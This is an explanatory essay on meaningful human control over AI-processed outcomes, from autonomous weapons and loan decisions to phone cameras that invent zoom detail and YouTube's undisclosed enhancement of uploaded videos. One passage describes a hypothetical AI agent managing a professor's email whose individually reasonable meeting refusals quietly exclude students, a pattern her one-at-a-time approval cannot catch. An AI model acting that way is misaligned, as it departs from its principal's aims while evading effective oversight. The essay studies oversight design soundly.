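# What human control over AI-processed outcomes means in consumer and high-stakes systems

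## What it means to control a result that an AI system has processed

Controlling a result that an AI system has processed takes more than receiving or approving it. The result may be something the system altered, such as a photograph, a text or a medical scan, or something it decided, such as a credit score, a dismissal or a military target. The most influential account of what control requires is called meaningful human control. It means control strong enough that the result responds to human reasons and that others can fairly hold some person responsible for it. The phrase comes from arguments about autonomous weapons in the early 2010s, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied it to cars, hospitals, hiring and art.

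Some AI systems alter material, while others make decisions. When a photo app brightens a picture taken in a dim restaurant, the user can look at the result and judge whether she likes it. An applicant has nothing similar to inspect if a lender's program refuses him a loan, and he may never learn how the program reached its decision. Some systems do both. Hospital software, for example, can rebuild a scan and then mark a suspected tumour on it.

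### Loops, approval and stakes

Engineers usually describe a person's role in an automated process in relation to a "loop". A person in the loop approves each result before it takes effect, like a loan officer who must confirm every refusal. A person on the loop watches the system run and can step in. A person over the loop sets goals and limits beforehand and reviews overall performance afterwards. This last arrangement has become more important with AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions on someone's behalf. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that checking an agent's every action would defeat the purpose of delegating to it, while reviewing only the overall results would catch slowly accumulating harms too late. Usage is not settled, and one of the taxonomies they draw on classes the "over the loop" arrangement as "on the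 loop".

Terms like "human in the loop" describe a person's place in a process but not what that person can do there. Much of what is called control is approval, which means accepting or refusing a finished result without shaping its content. Tapping "keep" on a brightened photo is approval, while dragging a slider until the candlelight looks right shapes the result. Approval can matter a great deal, as with a veto over a missile strike, but the person can still only choose from what the system proposes.

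A person's sense of control can differ from their actual effect on the result, so feeling in control does not prove that they are. For this reason, the driving study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires about drivers' experience with measurements of their behaviour and looks for an association between the two. Sometimes perceived and actual control do match. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. The two may not match in other cases, such as when a person feels in control because they have a stop button but does not know that it is broken.

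A person who can override a system's result may still not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites the usual psychological definition, on which people treat the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The paper adds that the bias is most likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational to turn one's attention to other tasks, and a long stretch without bad consequences can lead to learned carelessness.

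How much this control matters depends on how severe an error is, whether anyone can undo it, whether anyone notices it in time, and who bears the harm. A badly brightened photo is a minor error that affects only its owner, who can see it at a glance and go back to the original. A family wrongly refused a loan may lose a house, and a later approval will not always get it back. The lender may never notice the mistake, because an applicant who gets no loan has no chance to repay it. The applicant also bears most of the harm. Consumer products can have high stakes too, since errors by a partly automated car can kill its buyer or a cyclist who never chose to use it.

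### From the weapons debate to responsibility gaps

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered public debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36 that called for a positive obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats in Geneva, explained the need for the word "meaningful" with two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not substantively control anything.

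Many states preferred this formula to a ban. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, give three reasons: it left room for some autonomous functions, people without technical training could understand it, and it let diplomats avoid the old dispute over how to define autonomy. But UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, while others repeated the phrase without saying what should be controlled. Readers could then take it to mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack, which are very different demands.

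The demand for human control grew out of a worry about blame. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Abbink and colleagues trace the danger to three features of AI systems. The systems can act faster than people can intervene, even their designers may not fully understand them, and so many parties help build, buy and run them that each can point to another. Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist. An institution can always close one on paper by naming somebody, but that person may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they could hardly control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) object in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that blaming people who lacked the relevant control may be unfair, and that courts may find it hard to enforce. They therefore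 set out to define the real control on which responsibility has to rest.

### Tracking and tracing

This account of control draws on the philosophy of free will. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person must have "guidance control" over an ordinary action to be responsible for it. First, the process in the person that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances it would lead her to recognise strong reasons to do otherwise and act on them. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help and agrees that he ought to give it, but cannot leave the house, does not meet this condition. Second, the process must be the person's own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for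 that method and cannot blame the coin for the result. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond smoothly to reasons but does not meet the second condition, because the reasons are somebody else's.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is suitable for actions that involve machines because it does not require people to escape the chain of causes to be responsible. If people can be responsible for actions that have causes in the brain, they can still be responsible when some of the causes run through software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat the people and the machine together as the process that leads to the action, and they adapt each part of the theory to fit.

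Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and an example shows what it adds. A viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final and comes back to see Federer serving for the match against Nadal. Rain has in fact stopped play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final between the same two men. The viewer switches off, convinced that Federer has won, and later that day Federer does win. The belief is true and reasonable, yet it is not knowledge, because the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost. For a belief in some fact P to count as knowledge, Nozick requires two things besides its being true:

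- if P were not the case, the person would not believe P;
- if P were the case, the person would believe P.

To track the facts, a targeting system should register children at the target if they are there, and should not if they are not. The system must also respond to what the relevant people have reason to do, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on crisis-management technology, calls the first requirement world-tracking and the second reason-tracking.

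A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition, because the condition concerns what the system would do in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies without error. When somebody examined how it worked, it turned out to be detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would label a husky in a snowfield as a wolf. They require reliability suited to the system's purpose rather than perfection, and they expect a care robot to be more sensitive to a person's distress than a robot in a shop.

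The condition also leaves open whose reasons count. The reasons of the person at the controls don't automatically take priority over those of designers, legislators or the public authority that makes the traffic rules, so a car can satisfy the condition even if it prevents a driver in a hurry from speeding.

The tracing condition replaces ownership. Moral philosophers use "tracing" for cases like that of a drunk driver who may be incapable of responsible action when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. With complex machines, responsibility may also trace back to other people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system that takes over in split-second emergencies. Before flying the aircraft, the pilot ought to find out whether he will be able to do his duty in it. If he doesn't check and later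 finds that he can't, he is at fault for not checking. But he also has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if they failed in their work, they are at fault.

In its final form, the condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame or praise them for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Nobody intends any misuse, but there is still a responsibility gap because no one person has both kinds of understanding. This is probably the most useful part of the theory for civilian life, since a software vendor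 and its customer can easily split this understanding in the same way.

Having a person press a button is not enough for control. The person may have too little information, may be unable to influence the more important parts of the process, or may be psychologically unable to respond in the time available. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the image of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Control also does not require a person at the button. The military lawyer Mark Roorda argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can control an autonomous weapon with no operator involved at the moment of attack, because they will send it only where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work across distance and time, but they doubt that following a procedure guarantees the commander has the understanding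 that their tracing condition requires.

On this account, meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally acceptable, but it does not make the system good. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it in an unlawful attack anyway to gain a military advantage, satisfies both conditions for control. The weapon's behavior matches the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad, and there is no doubt about whom to prosecute.

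### Which reasons count

Much of the theory depended on which reasons counted as "relevant". According to Baum and colleagues, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later ordered reasons by their distance from the action. The intention to brake now is a near reason, while the plan to get home safely, and the values and norms behind such a plan, are distant ones. An automated car can respond correctly to every near reason, slowing, merging and yielding as it should, and still drive in a way that does not fit the plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

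Baum and colleagues show why the distinction matters with an invented example. A professor lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a decent reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. The refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to write at short notice. The professor cares about supervising students and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but no single refusal reveals it. A person who approves results one at a time would struggle to catch this kind of failure, however attentive she is.

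The word "reasons" is ambiguous in another way too. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which a person in fact acts on, from normative reasons, which really do count in favour of an action. Suppose a loan officer wrongly believes that people from a certain street do not repay. A program that copied her decisions would track her motivating reasons very well. According to Baum and colleagues' summary, Herman Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful control requires tracking normative reasons. The loan officer example shows the appeal of this view, but Veluwenkamp also points out a problem with it. On some moral theories, especially consequentialist ones, whatever makes the world better is a reason for anyone to act. A system that tracked such reasons would not be tracking any particular person's reasons, so tracking could no longer help to settle who is responsible.

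Baum and colleagues reply that reasons are tied to roles. The duty to make time for students belongs to the professor because she supervises them, so an agent that tracks this duty tracks her reason. They admit that this limits the theory to cases in which somebody occupies such a role, as a loan officer does. The owner of a holiday photo hardly occupies one, but the worry has less force there anyway, because in matters of taste a good result depends mostly on the user's own preference. They prefer to describe the whole task as closing a "control gap", which means building systems whose risk is morally acceptable, whereas the older discussion was about finding someone to blame.

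Creative work raises a further difficulty because people often do not know beforehand what they want to make. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an image generator for a cat in boots and gets one. The system's default style may still have determined nearly everything else about the picture, however many prompts the user wrote and whichever candidate they chose. Cao proposes applying tracking to the whole creative process. The creator's reasons must be free to develop in response to what the system produces, and rejecting a picture must change what comes next, not just discard that picture. Copyright law has its own tests of authorship, but on this view an author must determine a work's content closely enough to count as its maker, which requires much more than approving it.

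### Four properties for engineers

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) proposes four properties intended to give engineers the practical guidance that these ideas lack. It applies them to an automated car and to a program that scores job candidates' video interviews.

The proposal begins with the boundaries of use. Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated system can operate, and the proposal extends this to the situations in which it ought to operate. The people and the system also need compatible representations of the task and of each other. A car becomes dangerous when the driver believes the software is in control but the software assigns control to the driver. In hiring, the employer, the candidate and the scoring program may each apply a different definition of a word like "competence".

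The property with the widest use concerns the balance of power and blame. It amounts to an ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what is within their authority. A manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on the program's recommendations has the authority, but loses the ability that should support it by not engaging in the assessment. Finally, the links between what the system does and the human decisions that led to it should be explicit and open to inspection. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. They arrived at the four properties by pooling ideas across their disciplines and illustrated them with imagined scenarios, so the list is a reasoned proposal, and they leave it to others to measure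 whether systems with these properties cause less harm.

### The person on duty

A narrower line of work starts with the person an organisation appoints to oversee a system. Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and name four conditions this person needs to achieve it.

The person needs causal power, a real ability to change the system or its effects. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a program that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an intervention that the workplace routinely ignores. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line.

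The second condition is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. The person also needs self-control, which the job itself often makes difficult. If supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander, the oversight fails through no fault of the supervisor. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions. A racist who oversees an admissions system and marks down applicants of colour has the power, the knowledge and the self-control, but uses them to cause the harm that oversight should prevent.

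Sterz and colleagues hold that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, and that effective oversight consists of this responsibility plus fitting intentions. Someone without fitting intentions can therefore be fully responsible for a system and still be useless as a safeguard. Working conditions can undermine any of these four requirements. A few seconds per case may leave too little time to understand a warning. A duty to file a report after every override may discourage overrides that the overseer would find hard to justify in writing. An overseer who is also the decision-maker may face conflicting duties, such as a personnel manager who must check a hiring program for unfairness while also being answerable for inviting only the strongest candidates.

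*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions and breaks them into things that an organisation can check. Knowledge depends on whether the relevant signs of trouble are available to the overseer, and whether the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Power depends on whether the overseer has the permission, skill and willingness to act, and whether an intervention exists that works in the situation. The paper proposes judging the arrangement by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. It describes an illusion of human control when an organisation gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means.

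Power and understanding matter in both accounts, but tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people, machines and rules, whereas the conditions of oversight apply to a person in a post. An arrangement can therefore satisfy tracking and tracing even when nobody is on duty. The accounts also differ on intentions. The commander who orders the unlawful attack has meaningful control of his weapon, but he would fail as an overseer because his intentions are not fitting.

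### Three ambiguous words

A more basic complaint is that the phrase "meaningful human control" has no single meaning. Cao cites the philosopher Scott Robbins, who says it can be interpreted in several ways, and each of the three words adds to the ambiguity. "Meaningful" may describe the human, in which case that person must be qualified, since a layman cannot control a program that reads X-rays. It may describe the control, which is how most people understand it. Or it may refer to judgements that are meaningful in life, such as those of beauty or a person's worth, which people might want to make themselves however well a machine performed. "Human" may refer to the designer, the operator, the government or the person subject to the result. It may even mean only a human-like way of deciding, which a machine could in principle display with nobody present. "Control" may cover the training data,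 the inputs, the outputs or the choice of whether and where to use the system.

Researchers usually say that control can be defined separately for each field. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that their conditions for control depend on context and norms. Sterz and colleagues say they left words like "sufficient" vague on purpose, because knowledge that is ample for one job would be negligently low in another. Gaube and colleagues filled in a template of tasks, roles and interventions for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other.

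That is decent evidence that the conditions can be made specific. However, the people who wrote the template also ran the trial, and it showed that the exercise reveals hidden problems, not that it prevents errors. The answer is also better at removing vagueness than at settling which human matters, a choice left to whoever fills in the form. The template defines oversight staff as the people with assigned oversight duties. The task description can list a job candidate or a borrower as someone the system affects without giving that person any control over it.

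### The photo app and the loan program

In the restaurant photo example, the owner might want the picture dark because the room was dark and she liked it that way. If the app brightens every dim picture regardless, it tracks the light level rather than her reason. With a slider, the result begins to vary with what she wants, though it may still not serve her more distant reasons, such as wanting the album to be a faithful record of the evening. Tracing doesn't require her to understand the software herself, provided that somebody at the company knows what it does to pictures and accepts that users may hold them to account for it. She can also oversee the result well if the app shows her the versions side by side and keeps the original, since she can then see and reverse the change and has every motive to get it right, whereas without the original she can only approve it.

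The loan program is a harder case, even if a loan officer must confirm each refusal. The program ought to track reasons such as the lender's interest in repayment, the law against discrimination and the applicant's true circumstances. A simple test is to correct an error in the applicant's income and see whether the answer changes when it should. A program that relies on the applicant's postcode may predict well on average and still fail to track these reasons, like the classifier that looked at the snow. Tracing can fail as it did with the weapon if the developers, who know the model's weak spots, trust the officer to catch mistakes, while the officer, who accepts that the decision is hers, trusts the model.

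The loan officer's own control may be weak in every respect. If the lender's computer restores the original answer after she overrides it, her override is a pseudo-option. If overriding only leads to an unpleasant conversation with her manager, it is a real option, but she will seldom use it. She may see a score without the reasons for it, have two minutes for each file and earn a bonus for speed. All of these problems can be fixed, and an officer with time, information and a working override might well be effective.

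Even if the officer's position were repaired, the applicant would still have no control, and no interface can remove this difference between the loan and the photo. The person using the app can change the result and also lives with it, while the lender has power over the loan decision and the applicant bears the loss. A lender that set out to exclude certain applicants, and understood exactly how its program did so, would still have the program under meaningful human control.

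Five questions capture these differences and can be asked of any system. Who can change the result before it takes effect, and can they do more than accept or refuse it? How much can that person see of how the system works, the facts behind the result and the alternatives? Can anyone recover the original, which may be the unaltered photograph or, for a decision, the underlying facts and a fresh judgement of them? Who bears the consequences of an error? Who is accountable for it? The accountable person should be someone who understood the system and could have prevented the harm.

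## Phone pictures, from snapshots to evidence

In the restaurant example, an app changed the brightness of a photograph, and its owner could see the change at a glance. Phone cameras now do far more before anyone sees a picture, and some add details that the lens never recorded. These additions rarely matter in a holiday album, but a sheriff's office, a US senator and a murder defendant's lawyers have all used pictures with the same kind of processing where a wrong detail could do serious harm.

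### From the shutter to the saved file

A phone's sensor is a grid of tiny light meters, each behind a coloured filter, usually red, green or blue. It produces a grainy mosaic of single-colour readings, which a chip called the image signal processor turns into a photograph. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps: the chip removes noise, works out the colours missing at each point, corrects for the tint of the light, adjusts colour and tone, sharpens the result and enlarges it if the user has zoomed in.

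Much of the quality of phone pictures comes from merging frames. The camera takes a quick burst, and software aligns the frames and averages them. The scene is nearly the same in every frame while the noise is random, so averaging keeps the scene and cancels much of the noise. Noise falls with the square root of the number of frames, so averaging sixteen frames leaves a quarter of the noise of one. Google's HDR+ merges several images so that both the bright and the dark areas are correctly exposed. Inverse's *“Beyond Physics.” How Google Pushes Phone Photography Past Its Limits* lists HDR+ among the inventions that nearly every rival copied.

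Merging frames can also recover detail that no single frame contains. A hand always trembles a little, so each frame samples the scene at slightly different points. Google's older Super Res Zoom used these shifts of less than a pixel. Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) stresses that the extra detail was real, because it came from light that had reached the sensor.

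Software removes the remaining noise by smoothing out small differences between neighbouring pixels, which can also wipe away real texture such as grass or skin. It sharpens the image by raising the contrast along edges, which makes them easier to see but adds no information about them. Masud and colleagues point out that conventional methods like these often change an image's colours and tones but are not designed to create new content.

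Newer phones use neural networks trained on large collections of pictures for some of their image processing, especially the last steps. Makers use them mostly for night photography and digital zoom, where the sensor records least. These networks can produce hallucinated detail, meaning plausible image content that was not in the recorded signal. Most of it is a crisper edge or a bit of texture, which Masud and colleagues consider benign. They worry about cases where it changes what a picture means.

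### Why enlarging a picture means guessing

Suppose that brightness runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and that a small patch of a scene is too far away for the phone to resolve. A better camera would have recorded four pixels there, two above two. The phone records one, and its value is the average of the four. If the phone's pixel reads 50, the missing values satisfy this equation:

(a + b + c + d) / 4 = 50

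There are four unknowns and only one equation, so very different patches fit.

| Top row | Bottom row | What was there | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 90 | 10, 90 | a dark stripe beside a light one | 50 |
| 10, 10 | 90, 90 | a dark stripe above a light one | 50 |
| 90, 10 | 10, 90 | a diagonal pattern | 50 |
| 50, 50 | 50, 50 | plain grey | 50 |

If brightness comes in whole numbers from 0 to 100, exactly 686,901 different four-pixel patches have an average brightness of 50. The phone would have recorded 50 for all of them, so no amount of computing on that one value can show which patch was in front of the camera. A fourfold zoom makes this harder, since each recorded pixel must become sixteen. Hospital scanners that rebuild an image from few measurements have the same limitation.

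A program that enlarges pictures has to choose one of the candidates, and its training determines how. Suppose there are only two plausible originals, equally likely: the patch in the first row of the table and the same patch with dark and light swapped. If the program outputs plain grey, every pixel is off by 40 and the squared errors total 6,400 in either case. If it outputs one of the striped patches, it is exactly right half the time and off by 80 at every pixel the other half, so the total averages 12,800.

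A program trained to minimize squared error will therefore output grey, which is certainly wrong and looks blurred. Masud and colleagues explain that much of the recent progress in image quality came from replacing this kind of training with methods that reward a realistic look. Programs trained with the newer methods output stripes, which look much better, although the average squared error in this example is twice as large.

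Brick walls are predictable, so a model that has learned from thousands of them can guess the missing detail in another without going far wrong. But knowing what number plates generally look like doesn't help it work out the letters on a particular plate. In one of Masud and colleagues' hand-picked examples, an enlarging program turned the characters GQB on a plate into 608. In another, the word "mail" became "mall". Viewers can see that a blurred letter is hard to read, but they get no warning when a sharp letter is wrong.

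More frames can help where more training can't, because each slightly shifted frame supplies another equation. With enough frames, software can calculate the four values instead of guessing them.

### The Moon and the distant deer

In March 2023, a Samsung phone owner on Reddit posted a test of the company's much-advertised Moon pictures. MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023) describes how the tester shrank a detailed picture of the Moon to 170 by 170 pixels, clipped the brightest parts and blurred the rest until the surface features were heavily obscured. The tester then photographed this image on a monitor from a distance with a Galaxy phone. The phone's picture had considerably more detail than the image on the screen.

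The blur rules out frame merging as the explanation, because every frame showed the same blurred disc, with no finer detail to recover. The detail had to come from what the phone's model had learned about the Moon. The tester then tried two blurred moons side by side, and the phone added detail to one but left the other blurred. AppleMagazine's *Samsung Galaxy’s Space Zoom Moon Shots Found to Be Fake* also reports this experiment.

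According to a Samsung support page, a feature called Scene Optimiser recognises the Moon, the phone merges more than ten frames, and a "detail enhancement engine" removes the remaining noise and enhances the details. The phone also darkens the sky around the Moon in the early evening. Users who know about Scene Optimiser can switch it off in the settings. MacRumors reports that Samsung says it applies no overlays or texture effects. That may be literally true of a network that generates detail instead of pasting in a stored picture, but the distinction makes little difference to the photo the owner gets.

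The Moon suits this treatment because it always turns nearly the same face to Earth, so the added craters will usually be where real craters are. Even so, the added detail would have looked much the same if the facts had been different, so it fails the tracking condition, just as the belief of the tennis viewer who watched last year's final does. If a meteorite left a new mark on the Moon tonight, a model trained on older pictures would probably leave it out.

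Google extended the idea to almost any distant subject in August 2025. Its Pixel 10 Pro zooms up to 100 times, using what Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* calls the first diffusion model to run in the Pixel camera. Developers train a diffusion model by adding more and more noise to pictures and having the model learn to reverse the process. It can then make a picture from pure noise or, as on the Pixel, clean up a blurred, enlarged crop. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* explains that the model uses the shapes and colours that are there and "fills in the rest of the missing information", including detail that the sensor could not capture. By August 2026 the range had reached 120 times on the Pixel 11 Pro (Charlston, 2026, *The Pixel 11 series*).

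Google's samples include convincing pictures of a distant deer and an egret. Android Authority published a picture of a passenger jet at 100x zoom in which one engine was detached from the wing and the nose looked tacked on. The errors in the jet are obvious, but an error in the deer's coat would be much harder to notice.

Google switches the diffusion model off when the camera detects a person. Android Authority illustrated the reason by running a low-resolution face through a diffusion program eight times with identical settings. The eyes, eyebrows and hairline came out differently each time. As with the four pixels, but on a larger scale, many faces fit the same blur. The program was not Google's and the face was computer-generated, so the test is not evidence of how often a Pixel makes mistakes.

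The Pixel also saves the unprocessed photograph alongside the enhanced one, so its owner can compare the two and reject the model's work. This gives her much more control than Samsung's switch, which users have to find before they take the picture. Anyone she sends the picture to lacks this control, because they will normally receive only one version. Google writes a note about the AI processing into the file, but the recipient has to think to look for it.

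### YouTube's changes to finished videos

A phone processes a picture before its owner sees it, so an owner who keeps the picture has at least approved the result. But in 2025 YouTube altered videos after their makers had approved them. Tubefilter (2025) reports that as early as June, viewers noticed that faces and hair in some Shorts, the site's brief vertical videos, looked too clean and neat to belong to real people. In August the musician Rhett Shull, who had about 750,000 subscribers, published a video about the changes on his own channel and others, and said he would think such a clip was AI-generated if he came across it.

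YouTube then admitted that it had been experimenting with machine learning to make selected Shorts clearer, according to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning*. The company compared this to what phones do to photographs and insisted that it was machine learning, not AI. Neither point answers the creators' complaint that YouTube changed work published under their names without telling them, which applies whatever the technique is called. TechRadar responds to the phone comparison by saying that a phone changes an image before the user sees it, whereas these creators had already uploaded and approved their videos.

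The edit may have changed the picture only slightly, but some of the harm was to reputation. A musician can lose his viewers' trust if they suspect him of using AI, even though he did not make the edit. He may not find out about the edit unless somebody tells him, since he has little reason to rewatch his own upload.

On 26 August 2025 Rene Ritchie, YouTube's liaison to creators, promised an opt-out, which YouTube's *Video & audio quality enhancements* now describes. Creators can untick separate boxes for picture quality and sound in YouTube Studio's advanced settings, but only on a computer. The setting affects only future uploads. Viewers can switch between the original resolution and an artificially increased one.

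Creators therefore now have a real option, but those who never open that menu have agreed to the changes only formally. The choice also applies to a whole channel, and the help page describes no way to accept a correction for one dim video and refuse it for the next, which would let creators shape the result.

### What the makers think a photograph is

Samsung's best-known defence came from Patrick Chomet, its head of customer experience, in TechRadar's *‘There is no such thing as a real picture’*. Asked about a new editing tool, he recalled the dispute over the Moon and argued that any sensor only reproduces what is in front of it. If AI has already optimised the zoom, the focus and the scene, he said, there is no point at which a picture stops being real. The remark sounds more cynical on its own than in the interview, where Chomet went on to say that customers sometimes want to capture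 a moment as accurately and completely as possible and sometimes want to make something new. He added that people need to be able to tell the results apart, and that Samsung therefore adds a watermark and a note in the file when someone uses the tool.

"What's more real than your memory of it?" Isaac Reynolds, who runs Google's Pixel camera team, asked in the Inverse interview. His team's Best Take feature combines faces from several shots so that everyone in a group photograph is smiling, as they may well have been a moment earlier or later. A Google executive quoted in Slashdot's *Apple and Google Diverge on Photography Philosophy* conceded that such a picture may not be "authentic to a particular millisecond" but said it is authentic to the owner's memory.

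Apple's Jon McCormack took a more traditional view in 2024, calling a photograph "a personal celebration of something that really, actually happened", from a cup of coffee to a child's first steps. Gruber (2024), in *Nilay Patel’s iPhone 16 Pro Review Addresses the Nilay-Patel-iest of Questions*, found the answer thoughtful but noted that Apple was about to release a tool for erasing objects. *Apple’s Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers* reports that Apple then added more generative features to its Photos app for 2026, though McCormack stressed that the company was being more measured than its competitors.

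Google has meanwhile moved a little in the other direction. In an article from The Verge quoted by Gruber (2026), Reynolds now says that the gap between what two random people want from a camera "is growing dramatically", and that more people want pictures they feel are authentic or traditional. The Pixel 11 lets users choose and adjust a range of looks, from very detailed to soft and muted, according to Android Authority's *Pixel 11 takes on iPhone's Photographic Styles with Camera Looks* (2026). This gives people more influence over style but doesn't ensure that the details are true, since a soft, old-fashioned picture can also contain invented details.

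Chomet is right that no photograph is an unprocessed copy of the world, but some kinds of processing stay closer to the scene than others. When a phone merges ten frames, the result still depends on what was in front of the lens, whereas the craters on the blurred Moon did not. Reynolds's standard works for a keepsake, because the owner was there and can judge whether the smiles look right. It doesn't work for details she never noticed, such as the number plate of a passing car, or for anyone who wasn't there. McCormack's standard is about whether the event happened, so a picture can meet it and still get a detail wrong.

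All three men mainly describe what a picture should do for the person who took it. That is a reasonable standard for personal photographs, however copyright law treats the camera's contribution. But it doesn't protect a stranger in the background if the picture later becomes evidence.

### Getting the unaltered picture back

Saving two photographs, as the Pixel does, is simple, but the two can easily become separated. Masud and colleagues, a team from Samsung and the University of Toronto, propose that the picture file itself contain the means to undo the AI step. An earlier proposal would have stored a map of suspect pixels, which shows a viewer where a picture may be wrong but not what it looked like before.

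Their method relies on the fact that at the moment of capture the phone has both the picture that goes into the AI step and the picture that comes out. A small neural network learns to calculate the difference between them, so that anyone can later subtract it:

recovered picture = finished picture − predicted change

The network has two parts. The first, an encoder, summarises the finished picture around each pixel. The manufacturer trains the encoder in advance for one type of processing, such as zoom or night photography. The second part, a decoder, uses this summary and the pixel's position to predict how much the AI step changed the pixel. For every new photograph, the phone briefly retrains the decoder on the versions from before and after the AI step. Together the two parts take up 180 kilobytes, which is small enough to fit in an ordinary JPEG file. The training rewards only closeness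 to the earlier picture, not realism, so the method should not invent texture of its own.

Masud and colleagues tested this on ordinary photographs and text, both enlarged fourfold, and on dark scenes that an AI program had brightened. They compared it with a much larger network, at 64 megabytes, that estimated the earlier picture from the finished one alone. Scores are in decibels, and a score ten decibels higher means one-tenth the squared error.

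| Material | Guessing from the finished picture | With 180 KB of stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged photographs | 32.25 | 32.96 |
| Enlarged text | 27.22 | 31.26 |
| Brightened dark scenes | 23.04 | 36.34 |

The stored data made little difference for ordinary photographs but reduced the squared error for dark scenes to roughly a twentieth. It helped there because many different dark originals lead to the same brightened picture, and without a record nobody can tell how dark the real one was. In one example, a phone could scan a QR code before the picture was brightened but not afterwards, and the method made the code readable again.

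The recovered picture differs slightly from the earlier one. A score of 33 decibels means a typical error of about six steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. The picture is easily accurate enough to tell a G from a 6 in large print, but perhaps not to settle a dispute about a faint shadow.

A larger concern is that the tests may not represent real phones well. Manufacturers do not publish the pictures from inside their processing chips, so Masud and colleagues used substitutes. For the ordinary photographs, the "authentic" version was the output of a more cautious enlarging network. Retraining the decoder took about three seconds per picture on a powerful graphics processor, and they have not shown that a phone can do it fast enough. They also leave the protection of the stored data from tampering to others. Most importantly, the manufacturer has to build the method in, because the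 earlier picture exists only inside the camera.

Even a perfect version would return a blurred number plate rather than the true letters. That is still an improvement for an investigator, who can't use an unreadable plate to accuse the wrong person.

### What a provenance record can tell a viewer

Another approach is to attach a record of how a picture was made to its file and protect that record with a digital signature. Content Credentials are an industry standard for doing this, and the Pixel 10 adds them to every JPEG photograph its camera takes (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). The phone keeps the signing key in a security chip that is strongly resistant to tampering, and a protected clock adds the time even when the phone is offline. Each key signs only one picture, so nobody can use the keys to link an anonymous photograph to others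 by the same person.

Google labels every picture, not only those made with AI, because when only synthetic pictures carry a label, people wrongly assume that unlabeled ones are genuine. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Lynch and Hanna want viewers to distinguish instead between media with verifiable proof of how it was made and media without it.

A valid record can show which kind of software made the file, when, and whether somebody edited it with AI tools, but not whether the scene in front of the lens was what it seemed to be. If the Moon tester had used a phone with Content Credentials, the photograph of a computer monitor would have carried a valid record. A note that AI improved the zoom doesn't identify which letter on a number plate is wrong. A missing record proves very little, since most existing pictures never had one and taking a screenshot usually removes it.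 Lynch and Hanna say that the credentials are not the sole solution.

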